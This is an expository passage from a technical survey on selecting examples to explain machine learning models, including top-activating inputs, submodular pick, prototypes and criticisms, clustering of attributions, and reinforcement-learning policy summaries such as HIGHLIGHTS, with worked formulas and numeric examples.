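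Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, used each neuron's strongest examples directly, without a description of the neuron. They showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a vision neuron, with maps of where it was active, and asked whether the responses reflected one coherent visual feature. For language models, they sorted each neuron's top 20 texts into categories. Among neurons that recur across independently trained models, the share of code and mathematics rose with model size. Both analyses used only the strongest examples, so they could miss changes in how the neurons respond at lower activation levels.

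### The case for the strongest examples

People who use this rule argue first that features are active so rarely that a random sample would probably miss them. A learned feature active in 20 of the 50,000 fragments, the limit that Cunningham and colleagues set, has a 0.2% chance of appearing in five random ones. A reader would need about 7,500 random fragments for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would have to start again for the next feature. This comparison with random sampling is a little unfair, since some pipelines draw at random from only the inputs on which the feature is active.

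Strong activations should also give a clearer signal. Under superposition, the directions of different properties overlap. If two directions overlap by 0.1, a property with strength 5 along one adds 0.5 along the other. This interference can look like a weak activation but will seldom produce a strong one. One learned feature that Cunningham and colleagues studied is consistent with this: its strongest activations were almost all on apostrophes, and the weaker ones included other punctuation.

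Dravid and colleagues used one neuron to pick out the JavaScript in a collection of code in several programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection. The selection was nearly identical to the real JavaScript subset, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of the selection that is correct with the share of the target that it recovers, and 1 is perfect.) Another neuron that was also active on JavaScript scored 0.09 by the same method, against 0.06 for a random selection. Someone who had seen a few JavaScript examples for each neuron could easily have given both the same description.

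The procedure is also cheap. Puri and colleagues found the strongest examples for all 239,616 neurons of Google's Gemma 2 model in 185 hours on one graphics processor, at a cost of about 77 cents per thousand neurons. Learned features cost more, up to $32 per thousand, because the team processed one layer at a time. EleutherAI estimates that a language model could describe 1.5 million learned features for $1,300 to $8,500, depending on the model, whereas earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. At these prices, a developer can have every component described and then search the descriptions for a word such as "watermark", without first suspecting any particular component.

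Anyone who selects the strongest-activating inputs from the same pool, using the same model, gets the same list, whereas a random pick changes with each draw. The list still depends on the pool. Researchers studying the language model BERT found that the sentences that activated one neuron most strongly could suggest different concepts in different datasets. Choi and colleagues give a more practical reason for choosing the strongest examples, which is that earlier work had often found them useful, but they acknowledge that examples from the rest of the activation range might add something.

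### Whether the examples help people predict activations

The scores above measure whether a language model can predict activations. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one unit of an image classifier, then two new photographs, and had to say which photograph activated the unit strongly. The reference images were either photographs from the dataset that produced extreme activations or synthetic images that an algorithm had generated to produce such activations.

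Participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, where guessing would give 50%. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With only one reference image, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. The photographs' advantage was surprising because the researchers had included them as a simple baseline for the synthetic images.

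The task favoured photographs because the two images that participants judged were also photographs. It was also fairly easy, since one image activated the unit strongly and the other did not. A participant could pass by noticing, for example, that all the reference images contained dogs, without knowing whether the unit responded to the dogs' ears, their fur or the grass behind them.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021), Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues showed participants two copies of a photograph, each with a grey square in a different place, and asked which square changed a unit's activation more. Participants who had seen no reference images were right 60% of the time, presumably because covering the main object is often a good guess. Synthetic reference images raised this to 68%, and other types, including photographs from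 the dataset, raised it to 66 or 67%. The differences between types are within the margin of error.

Top examples therefore helped people considerably in recognising which images activate a unit. In the second experiment, which is closer to what an explanation is for, they improved people's ability to identify which part of an image is responsible by only six or seven percentage points. Neither experiment gives a reason to prefer synthetic images to photographs, which are easy to find by sorting a dataset by activation.

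### Ranking by relevance to the output

A component can be very active without affecting the model's answer. Suppose a classifier's score for "zebra" is ReLU(c − d), where c responds to stripes and d to roads. On a photograph of a pedestrian crossing, c = 10 and d = 12, so the score is 0. On a photograph of a zebra, c = 6 and d = 0, so the score is 6. Ranking the photographs by c puts the crossing first, although its stripes contributed nothing to the score.

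Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) propose ranking inputs by a component's contribution to the output instead, in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They build on an attribution method that starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

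Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to j. Ordinary attribution continues to the pixels and reports only the totals there. Concept Relevance Propagation also records how much relevance reaches a chosen component and ranks inputs by that amount. In the example, c receives a relevance of 6 for the zebra and 0 for the crossing, so the order reverses. The method can also continue backwards from that component alone to produce a saliency map for it, which shows where to crop the example.

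The two rankings are the same if a component feeds the output directly with a fixed positive weight w, because its relevance is then w × c. They differ when other components determine whether the activation matters, as d does here, and this is common in deep networks. Relevance also depends on the chosen output, so a stripe detector can have one list of examples for "zebra" and another for "tiger". This makes the method more informative about particular predictions, but it needs a backward pass for each output of interest. A language model scores every possible next token at every position, so someone must first choose which of these outputs to examine.

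Two findings suggest that the distinction matters for language models. Choi and colleagues found that neurons with high attribution for a behaviour sometimes had activations below the range of their top examples, so the descriptions might not apply to those texts. Puri and colleagues compared descriptions based on strong examples with a method that uses no examples but lists the ten words that a learned feature promotes most. They then changed the feature's activation and measured how far this could increase the share of the model's outputs that matched the description, on a scale from 0 to 1. The word lists scored 0.29 and the descriptions from strong examples scored 0.21. On clarity, which concerns the inputs that activate the feature, the word lists scored 0.38 and the descriptions scored 0.57. Neither study tested examples ranked by relevance, but both indicate that the inputs that activate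 a component most can be a poor guide to its effect on the output.

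## Choosing a small set that covers the model's behaviour

A developer deciding whether to deploy a model cannot rely on lists of top-activating examples. At 20 texts per neuron, she would have to read more than nine million texts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone. Many researchers have therefore looked for a small set of inputs that represents the model's overall behaviour. The value of an input then depends on what else is in the set. If a classifier handles two photographs in the same way, someone who has studied one learns little from the other.

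Researchers disagree about whether the set should cover the input features the model uses, the kinds of input in the pool, the model's strategies for reaching its answers, or its outputs.

### Submodular pick

Ribeiro and colleagues want the set to cover the input features that matter to the model. Their algorithm, *submodular pick*, starts by running LIME on all n inputs in the pool. It stores the results in an explanation matrix W, which has a row for each input and a column for each input feature:

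Wᵢⱼ = |weight of feature j in the explanation of input i|

For text, the columns are words, and most entries are zero because each explanation uses only a few words. The algorithm then gives each feature an importance for the whole pool:

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ)

The square root keeps common features from dominating. If all non-zero weights are 1, a word that appears in 100 explanations counts ten times as much as a word that appears in one.

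The coverage of a set V is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of its explanations:

c(V) = Σⱼ Iⱼ · 1[Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some i in V]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so a feature counts once no matter how many of the chosen inputs contain it. The aim is to find the set of at most B inputs with the highest coverage. The algorithm builds a set greedily, repeatedly adding the input that raises coverage most.

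Suppose the pool has five texts, the budget is two, and all non-zero weights are 1. Word b appears in three explanations, so its importance is √3 ≈ 1.73. Word c appears in two, which gives √2 ≈ 1.41, and a, d and e each have an importance of 1.

| Input | Words in its explanation | Gain as the first choice | Gain once x₂ is in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | a, b | 2.73 | 1.00 |
| x₂ | b, c | 3.15 | – |
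| x₃ | b | 1.73 | 0 |
| x₄ | d, e | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| x₅ | c | 1.41 | 0 |

The greedy algorithm takes x₂ and then x₄, for a coverage of 5.15 out of a possible 6.15. The two inputs with the highest individual scores, x₂ and x₁, reach only 4.15 together because both contain b. The chosen set leaves out the rare word a, and covering it as well would need a budget of three.

### Why greedy selection comes close to the best set

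Finding the best set is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm that always finds it. A pool of 1,000 inputs contains about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten. The greedy algorithm needs only about 10,000 coverage calculations to choose ten inputs, but it can miss the best set. Suppose it must choose two of three explanations, which contain the words {a, b, c}, {b, c, d, e} and {d, e, f}. It picks the second first, for a coverage score of 5.66, and can then add only a or f, which raises the score to 6.66. The first and third together cover all six words and score 7.66.

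The loss is limited because coverage has diminishing returns, so an input never adds more to a set than to a smaller part of that set. In the table, the gain from x₁ falls from 2.73 to 1 once x₂ has covered b. Mathematicians call such functions submodular, and Nemhauser and colleagues used this property in 1978 to prove a bound on the greedy algorithm.

Let OPT be the coverage of the best set of B inputs, and let c be the coverage that the greedy algorithm has reached so far. Adding the whole best set would raise coverage to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding its B members separately must sum to at least OPT − c, so at least one member would gain (OPT − c)/B or more. The greedy algorithm takes the largest gain available, and therefore closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap in each round. After B rounds,

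remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/B)ᴮ × OPT < OPT/e

The greedy set therefore always has at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) gives the exact bound, which is a little higher for small sets, at 75% for two inputs and 65% for ten. In the example with three explanations, the greedy set reached 87%.

### What submodular pick misses and what it costs

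This guarantee applies to coverage as the formula defines it, which is a narrow measure of the model's behaviour. The measure inherits any errors in LIME's explanations. It also discards the sign of each weight by taking absolute values, so a word that counts towards "atheism" in one post and against it in another counts as covered once either post is chosen. The formula also ignores combinations of words, so once x₂ is in the set, x₃ adds nothing, even if x₃ is the only text that shows the model responding to b by itself.

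A rare feature has low importance, but the chosen set can still include it. In a pool of 1,000 inputs with equal weights, a feature that appears in 20 explanations has an importance of 4.5, compared with 22.4 for one that appears in 500. Ten explanations of ten words each can contain up to 100 different words, so submodular pick is likely to include the rare feature if only a few dozen others rank above it. If hundreds rank above it, submodular pick may be less likely to include it than a random choice of ten inputs, which has an 18% chance.

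Submodular pick has to explain every input before it can select any, even though selection and attribution are separate tasks in principle. At the speed Ribeiro and colleagues report for a laptop, explaining 1,000 predictions of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) takes up to 50 minutes, while 1,000 images would take about a week. The selection also depends on the attribution method, since a different method would produce a different W. A developer who wants to compare two attribution methods on the selected inputs must first choose one of them for the selection.

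In Ribeiro and colleagues' user studies, submodular pick did better than random selection, but few researchers developed alternatives to it for text. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) sort methods for explaining language models into ten kinds. One kind selects examples that represent the model, and the only method they list for it is submodular pick with LIME.

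### Prototypes and criticisms

An approach that takes less compute is to choose typical inputs, called prototypes, without computing any attributions. One way to do this is k-medoids clustering, which *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) describes as clustering that uses actual data points as the group centres.

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone are seldom enough. They cite research on firefighters as evidence that people use examples to make complex decisions, but people also over-generalise from the examples they have seen. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore selects both prototypes and *criticisms*, which are inputs that the prototypes represent badly.

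It needs a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a pool x₁, …, xₙ and prototypes z₁, …, zₘ, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The average similarity within the pool is fixed, so MMD² depends only on the choice of prototypes. It falls when the prototypes resemble many inputs in the pool and rises when they resemble each other. The algorithm is again greedy and at each step adds the input that lowers MMD² most.

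A simplified version of the watermark problem shows what this favours. Suppose that any two marked images have similarity 1, as do any two unmarked images, while a marked and an unmarked image have similarity 0. If a share s of the pool and a share q of the prototypes are marked, the formula reduces to

MMD² = 2(s − q)²

When 2% of the images in the pool are marked (s = 0.02), a set of ten unmarked prototypes has a discrepancy of 0.0008. Replacing one of them with a marked image raises the discrepancy to 0.0128. The algorithm first selects a marked image as its 26th prototype, so a small set that matches the pool's distribution should leave the marked images out.

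*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) describes ProtoDash, a variant of MMD-critic that changes this by giving each prototype a non-negative weight. In the example, one unmarked image with weight 0.98 and one marked image with weight 0.02 match the pool exactly.

MMD-critic relies on criticisms to find what the prototypes miss. It selects them with a witness function:

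w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, zⱼ)

w(x) is positive if inputs like x are more common in the pool than among the prototypes, and negative if they are less common. The algorithm chooses criticisms with a large |w(x)|, and adds the term log det K, where K is the matrix of similarities between the criticisms, to make them differ from each other. If all the prototypes are unmarked, w is 0.02 for marked images and −0.02 for unmarked ones, so |w| is the same for both. But two criticisms of the same kind would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so any pair of criticisms must contain one marked image.

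Real pools contain many kinds of unusual input, and a small set can include only a few of them. When Kim and colleagues ran MMD-critic on ImageNet photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. A viewer would still have to work out what was unusual about each one.

The greedy algorithm has the 1 − 1/e guarantee here too, but only for some kernels. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, lists conditions under which it holds. One is that the similarity between different inputs must not exceed k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3), where k* is the similarity of an input to itself. For 1,000 inputs, this limit is about a billionth of k*. With such a kernel, inputs barely resemble each other, so no prototype can represent other inputs. The greedy algorithm may work well with more useful kernels,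 but these conditions do not guarantee it.

### Making prototypes depend on the model

The model f does not appear in the formula for MMD². Unless f enters through the kernel, MMD-critic selects the same images whether the classifier relies on the watermark or ignores it, so the result describes the data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* accordingly calls it a "before the model" method. A kernel that compares pixels would not produce the example's clean split between marked and unmarked images, because a small watermark changes few pixels. For the dog photographs, Kim and colleagues compared images using 2,048 numbers that a trained network had computed for each one. Their kernel therefore reflected which dogs that network represented as similar, although they were not trying to explain that network.

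Kim and colleagues suggested model-dependent kernels as future work, and all three later took part in building a method that uses one. In *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018) represent each input by the direction in which the model's parameters θ would have to move to fit it better:

u(x) = ∂ log p(x | θ)/∂θ, evaluated at the trained θ

k(x, y) = u(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ u(y)

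F is the average of u(x)u(x)ᵀ over the data. Two inputs are similar if the same small change in the parameters would improve the model's fit to both.

In a simple logistic classifier, u(x) is the input multiplied by the difference between its true label and the predicted probability. Its entry for the watermark's weight is zero for every unmarked image, and F⁻¹ tends to magnify entries that are rarely non-zero. A small mark can therefore separate two photographs that otherwise look almost the same. Khanna and colleagues used the kernel to find training examples that account for a chosen group of test predictions, which is closer to explaining given inputs than to selecting new ones. The kernel would also work in MMD-critic, with the whole pool as candidates.

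### Clustering the heatmaps

A model can also enter the selection through its attributions. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, treat saliency maps as data and sort them into groups. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis, has four steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for every image of interest, usually all images of one class. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, the method of passing the output score backwards that Achtibat and colleagues later built on.
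2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Apply spectral clustering, which connects similar maps in a network and looks for groups with few connections between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to identify well-separated groups, and show these to a person.

A basic form of spectral clustering puts the similarities between maps in a matrix A and computes the eigenvalues of D − A, where D is the diagonal matrix of A's row sums. If the maps form four groups with no connections between them, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. A few weak connections between groups raise some of these zeros slightly, so a jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups.

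Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag, a line of text in one corner crediting the picture's source. One classifier, which was not a neural network, had learned to rely on the tag. When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" fell sharply, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

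Spectral Relevance Analysis sorted the saliency maps of the horse pictures into four groups. They highlighted:

- the horse and rider
- the source tag in portrait-format pictures
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- the source tag in landscape-format pictures

The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at individual saliency maps, so the method recovered a known flaw. The flaw was also not hard to find, since ten random horse pictures have an 89% chance of including at least one with a tag.

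Better evidence for the method comes from a flaw it helped find in a neural network trained on the same collection. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of photographs that were not square. For aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they inspected saliency maps for all 20 classes by hand, but the eigenvalues for "aeroplane" showed clearly separated groups. The researchers then changed the padding, which strongly affected the network's output.

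Spectral Relevance Analysis can handle images, unlike submodular pick, because it compares maps position by position. This works for a tag in a corner or padding along an edge, but images with a watermark that can appear anywhere may be spread over many groups. The source tag probably split into two groups because of a mild form of this problem, since resizing portrait and landscape pictures to the same shape puts the tag in different places.

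The method groups the images, but someone still has to choose which ones to look at. An obvious rule is to take one or two from each group, so that a group with 2% of the images gets as much space as a group with half of them. Prototypes without weights instead give more space to larger groups. Taking images from each group helps represent small groups only if the clustering separates them in the first place. The horse pictures do not test this, because one in five has a tag, a much larger share than 2%.

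Separate groups can reflect sensible distinctions as well as flaws. Kage and Andreadis (2021), in *Class Introspection*, cluster attributions within each predicted class to find kinds of input that the labels do not distinguish. In their example, a classifier for apples and oranges might recognise red and green apples differently, although the dataset labels both as apples. A person has to decide whether a group shows a sensible distinction like this or a mistake like the source tag.

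### Clustering sufficient input subsets

A saliency map can spread small scores over many pixels, which makes maps hard to compare. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, propose clustering a more compact kind of explanation. Suppose a classifier makes a decision whenever f(x) is at least a threshold τ. A *sufficient input subset* S is a smallest set of input features for which

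f(x_S) ≥ τ

where x_S keeps the features in S and replaces all others with their average values.

Testing every possible subset would take too long, so the method uses an approximate search. It repeatedly masks the remaining feature whose masking lowers the model's output f least, until all the features are masked. It then restores features in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until f reaches the threshold τ again. The restored features form one sufficient subset. The search masks these features and repeats the process on the rest of the input, stopping when what remains can no longer reach τ.

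If a classifier answers "granny smith" when it detects either the apple or the watermark, a photograph with both has two sufficient subsets, the apple and the watermark. If the classifier needs both, the only sufficient subset contains both.

This search takes a lot of computation. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 input features, so finding the first subset by masking them one at a time takes 784 + 783 + … + 1 runs, or about 308,000. Many of these runs can be done in parallel.

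Carter and colleagues then collect the subsets from many inputs that received the same decision and group them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours and treats the others as noise. For text, the distance between two subsets is one minus the fraction of their distinct words that they share. For example, {creme, brulee, decadent} and {creme, brulee, exceptional} share two of four distinct words, so their distance is 0.5.

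One network predicted aroma ratings from beer reviews. Its clusters for positive ratings included one about crème brûlée, one about fruit such as mango and pineapple, and one of words like "amazing" and "wonderful". For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the subsets for the digit 4 formed eight clusters. One consisted of parallel slanted lines, a pattern that no other digit contains.

Clustering two models' subsets together can show how the models differ. Carter and colleagues compared the beer-review network with another that had similar accuracy. The clusters for "delicious" and "very nice" came entirely from one network, while 70% of the subsets in a cluster around "complex aroma" came from the other. The network that relied on "delicious" was apparently less able to tell praise for aroma from praise for taste. A person could see this by reading a few subsets from each cluster.

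DBSCAN may treat a rare behaviour as noise if the pool has too few examples of it to form a cluster. Kage and Andreadis give five points as a typical minimum. If 2% of the images have a watermark, a pool of 200 contains only four examples, while a pool of 1,000 contains 20. A larger pool makes rare behaviour easier to find but requires computing more explanations.

### Choosing explanations that predict the rest of the pool

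Seppäläinen and colleagues use a more direct test of whether a few explanations can stand for the whole. They noticed that an explanation fitted to one input often works almost as well for its neighbours, which makes many explanations redundant. Their method, ExplainReduce, treats each explanation gᵢ as a small model and uses it to predict f on every input in the pool. An explanation covers input xⱼ if its error there is within a tolerance ε:

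ℓ(gᵢ(xⱼ), f(xⱼ)) ≤ ε

where ℓ measures the size of the error. The coverage of a set is the share of the pool that at least one of its explanations covers. The method selects explanations greedily, with the same guarantee as submodular pick. If each explanation comes from a different input, the selection also gives a set of inputs to examine.

The two definitions of coverage can lead to different choices. For the function f(x) = |x|, a linear explanation has slope 1 to the right of zero and slope −1 to the left. Submodular pick ignores the sign and counts both explanations as using the same feature, so any single input gives full coverage. ExplainReduce needs one input from each side, because neither line matches the function on the other side.

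ExplainReduce can also favour inputs with a watermark. In the first section's toy model, f(x) = 3x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 4x₃, LIME gives the watermark x₃ no weight on an unmarked image. Its formula is then wrong by 4 on every marked image, so it covers only 98% of a pool in which 2% are marked. An explanation from a marked image includes the 4x₃ and covers the whole pool, so ExplainReduce would choose a marked image first. One explanation can cover the whole pool because the toy model is linear. In a deep network, the explanation of a marked image may not apply to many others, and covering the marked 2% of the pool could then raise coverage by at most 0.02.

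Seppäläinen and colleagues also offer a version that minimises the average error, which gives more weight to inputs on which the other explanations fail badly, and a version that combines the two aims. They report that for many problems, as few as five explanations chosen from hundreds could imitate the model faithfully. Their method requires explanations that can be used to make predictions for new inputs. A linear formula based on a loan applicant's income and age can be applied to another applicant, but LIME's weights for the regions of one photograph cannot be applied to a different photograph.

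## Choosing high-stakes situations and likely errors

A representative set consists mostly of ordinary situations, because most situations are ordinary. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car, which a reviewer could end up watching sit in traffic for an hour. Someone deciding whether to ride in the car would rather know what it does when a person steps into the road. On this view, a reviewer who can examine only a few situations should choose those where a mistake would have serious consequences or where the model is likely to make one.

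The expected loss on an input is the probability of an error multiplied by its severity, so both matter when choosing which inputs to explain. In practice, researchers usually estimate only one of the two. Work on agents focuses on severity, while work on classifiers focuses on finding errors.

### How HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips

An agent passes through far more states than anyone can watch, so researchers make *policy summaries*, short sets of states or clips that show how it behaves. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) classify these summaries as explanations of an agent's overall behaviour, suitable for any audience. They classify saliency maps as explanations of single decisions, for developers and experts.

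HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced, relies on *Q-values*. Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

If three actions have Q-values of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, the importance is 0.2, and the agent expects about the same return whichever it takes. If the values are 8, 3 and −2, the importance is 10. The first case is like a driver choosing between two city streets that take equally long, and the second is closer to a driver approaching the motorway exit they need.

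The algorithm runs while the agent plays and keeps a list of the k most important states so far. At each step, it does the following:

1. Compute I(s) for the current state.
2. Add s if the list has room. If the list is full, add s only if it is more important than the least important entry, and drop that entry.
3. Save a clip of the states around s, so that a viewer can see what led to the decision and what came of it.
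4. After adding a state, ignore the states that follow for a set interval, so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir ran 50 simulated games of Ms. Pac-Man per agent and kept five clips of 40 states each, so the viewer saw 200 states in total. Each clip contained the important state, the 29 states before it and the ten after it. The interval was 50 states.

Because of the interval, a clip's score can be lower than the importance of some states it shows. Suppose the lowest score in the list is 3, and importance rises from 4 to 6 to 10 in consecutive states as a ghost closes in on Pac-Man. The algorithm accepts the state that scores 4 and ignores the next two. The clip still shows them, but its score in the list is 4, so a later state that scores 5 could replace it.

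The five most important moments may also be five similar escapes from a ghost. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and can replace only that one. Suppose a summary contains two escapes that score 10 and 9, and a scene that scores 4 in which Pac-Man eats a power pellet. Under the original rule, a third escape that scores 9.5 would replace the pellet scene. Under the new rule, it can replace only the escape it resembles more, so the pellet scene stays.

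HIGHLIGHTS-DIV protects variety only among situations already in the summary. A new kind of situation must still score higher than the most similar one in the summary, however little they have in common. If a chance to eat a ghost scores 8 and the most similar situation is the escape that scores 9, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV rejects the ghost, although the original algorithm would have let it replace the pellet.

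HIGHLIGHTS is still used as a baseline, as in a user study in *From Actions to Words* (2025), which develops written summaries of agents.

### Critical states

Amir and Amir point out that their formula may not make sense when an agent has many possible actions. On almost any stretch of road, some steering angle would put the car in a ditch, so nearly every state would look important even though no competent driver considers that angle. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compare the best action with the average action instead. They call a state critical if

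maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

where |A| is the number of actions and t is a threshold. Another version, which Amitai and Amir use in work described below, compares the best action with the second-best. The three formulas can disagree sharply:

| Q-values | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1, 5.0, 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 8, 3, −2 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
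| 8, 7.9, −2 | 10 | 3.4 | 0.1 |

The last row could describe a car that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right but must not drive straight on. Comparing the best two actions makes this state look unimportant, which seems wrong for a reviewer worried about accidents. The average is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on how the designer divides up the actions. If the list included ten slightly different ways to pass on the left, the average would rise and the state would seem less critical. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that the definition of importance has to vary between environments because the possible actions do.

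Huang and colleagues also give a definition that needs no Q-values. It uses the probabilities π(a|s) with which the agent chooses its actions, and calls a state critical if their entropy is low:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s) < t

If an agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q), Q-values of 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9 give an entropy of 1.095, just below the maximum of 1.099 for three actions. Q-values of 8, 3 and −2 give an entropy of 0.04, because the agent takes the best action more than 99% of the time. Low entropy can't identify high-stakes states for an agent that always takes its preferred action, however small the advantage, since every state then has an entropy of zero. Huang and colleagues therefore trained their agents with an extra reward for acting randomly, which an agent can collect with little loss of other reward wherever the choice of action hardly matters.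 Even then, they found the Q-values more reliable, because an agent may raise its entropy in ways unrelated to the stakes.

One study recorded 10,000 timesteps of simulated driving and kept the 1,000 most critical states. It grouped these into ten clusters by the activations of the network's last hidden layer, then showed the most critical state from each cluster. This ensures variety more firmly than HIGHLIGHTS-DIV does, because every cluster contributes a state even if its most critical one ranks low overall.

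The viewer has to compare the agent's critical states with her own. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a self-driving car treats stopping as critical at a red light, for a pedestrian on a crossing and at an empty crossing. One person might refuse to ride in the car because stopping at an empty crossing is a mistake. Another might accept the ride but prepare to take over if someone crosses the road where there is no crossing, because no such state appeared. That inference is risky when the summary has only ten states, since the missing situation may have been critical to the agent but left out because another state was chosen from its cluster. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that viewers have to generalise correctly to notice what is missing.

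All these scores come from the agent's own estimates, so a poorly trained agent may fail to rate a dangerous state as important.

### Rare moments, hard moments and surprising ones

High stakes are only one reason to show a state. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for several kinds of situation in the record of an agent's experience:

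- States that the agent visits very often or very rarely. Frequent states show its usual conduct, and rare ones may show where it lacks experience.
- States in which it has consistently taken the same action, or has tried many different ones. The measure is the entropy above divided by its maximum, so an agent that splits its choices evenly between two of four actions scores 0.5.
- Local minima and maxima, which are states that the agent values no more, or no less, than every state that can follow.
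- Sequences that lead from a local minimum to a local maximum, which show how the agent gets out of trouble.

An uncertain state is almost the opposite of a critical state, which is defined by low entropy. Huang and colleagues look for critical states to see what the agent does when it is sure that the choice matters. Sequeira and Gervasio also look for states where the agent hesitates, because a developer could help it there. Both kinds of state are useful, but selecting only for low entropy would miss the uncertain ones. The record can cover the agent's training as well as its finished behaviour, so it can also be used to find situations that were hard to learn.

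Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, start from the viewer. A state is informative if seeing the agent's action there would help her predict its actions elsewhere. They choose a set T of k states with their actions to maximise

ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), M is a model of how the viewer generalises, π̂ is the policy she would infer from T, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. This resembles ExplainReduce, which judges a few explanations by how well they predict the rest of the pool, except that the predictions now come from a simulated person.

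Lage and colleagues try two models of that person. An imitator expects the agent to do what it did in similar states. A goal-inferrer infers the agent's goal and predicts the actions that would achieve it. Suppose an agent crosses a grid of coloured tiles to reach a blue one. The goal-inferrer learns something about the whole grid from that path, while the imitator learns mainly about tiles with similar surroundings.

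Lage and colleagues use two 24-state summaries of an agent on a nine-by-nine grid to show what happens when a designer wrongly guesses how people will infer the agent's behavior. With the summary designed for goal inference, a simulated goal-inferrer correctly predicted 91% of the agent's other actions, but a simulated imitator predicted only 24%. With the summary designed for imitation, the imitator predicted 63% and the goal-inferrer 20%, which is no better than guessing. They picked these summaries because they showed the mismatch, but averages over 75 runs in each of three environments mostly showed the same pattern. People used both ways of inferring, depending on the task, so a designer can't simply choose one.

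By this standard, a high-stakes state can be a poor choice. If viewers already expect a car to brake for a pedestrian, watching it brake teaches them little about what it will do elsewhere. An inspector may still want to see it, because the expectation might be wrong.

### Showing where two agents part ways

Separate summaries of two agents may not help someone choose between them. Amitai and Amir (2021) observe in *I Don't Think So* that two good agents will often assign the most importance to the same states and act alike in them. The agents' HIGHLIGHTS summaries then look the same even if the agents behave differently in much of the game.

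The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm runs one agent and checks at each step which action the other would have taken. When the actions differ, the second agent takes over a copy of the game for a few steps (five in the game Frogger, ten in a driving simulator), and the algorithm records both continuations. It then returns to the point of disagreement and lets the first agent continue. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the agent in control determines which states come up.

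A difference in action may not matter. Two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place, even if each agent considered the other's choice a mistake. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by where they lead. They rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, take the highest as the agent's value for a state, and add the two agents' values together. The importance of a disagreement is the difference between these sums at the ends of the two continuations:

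|V(s₁) − V(s₂)|, with V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s)

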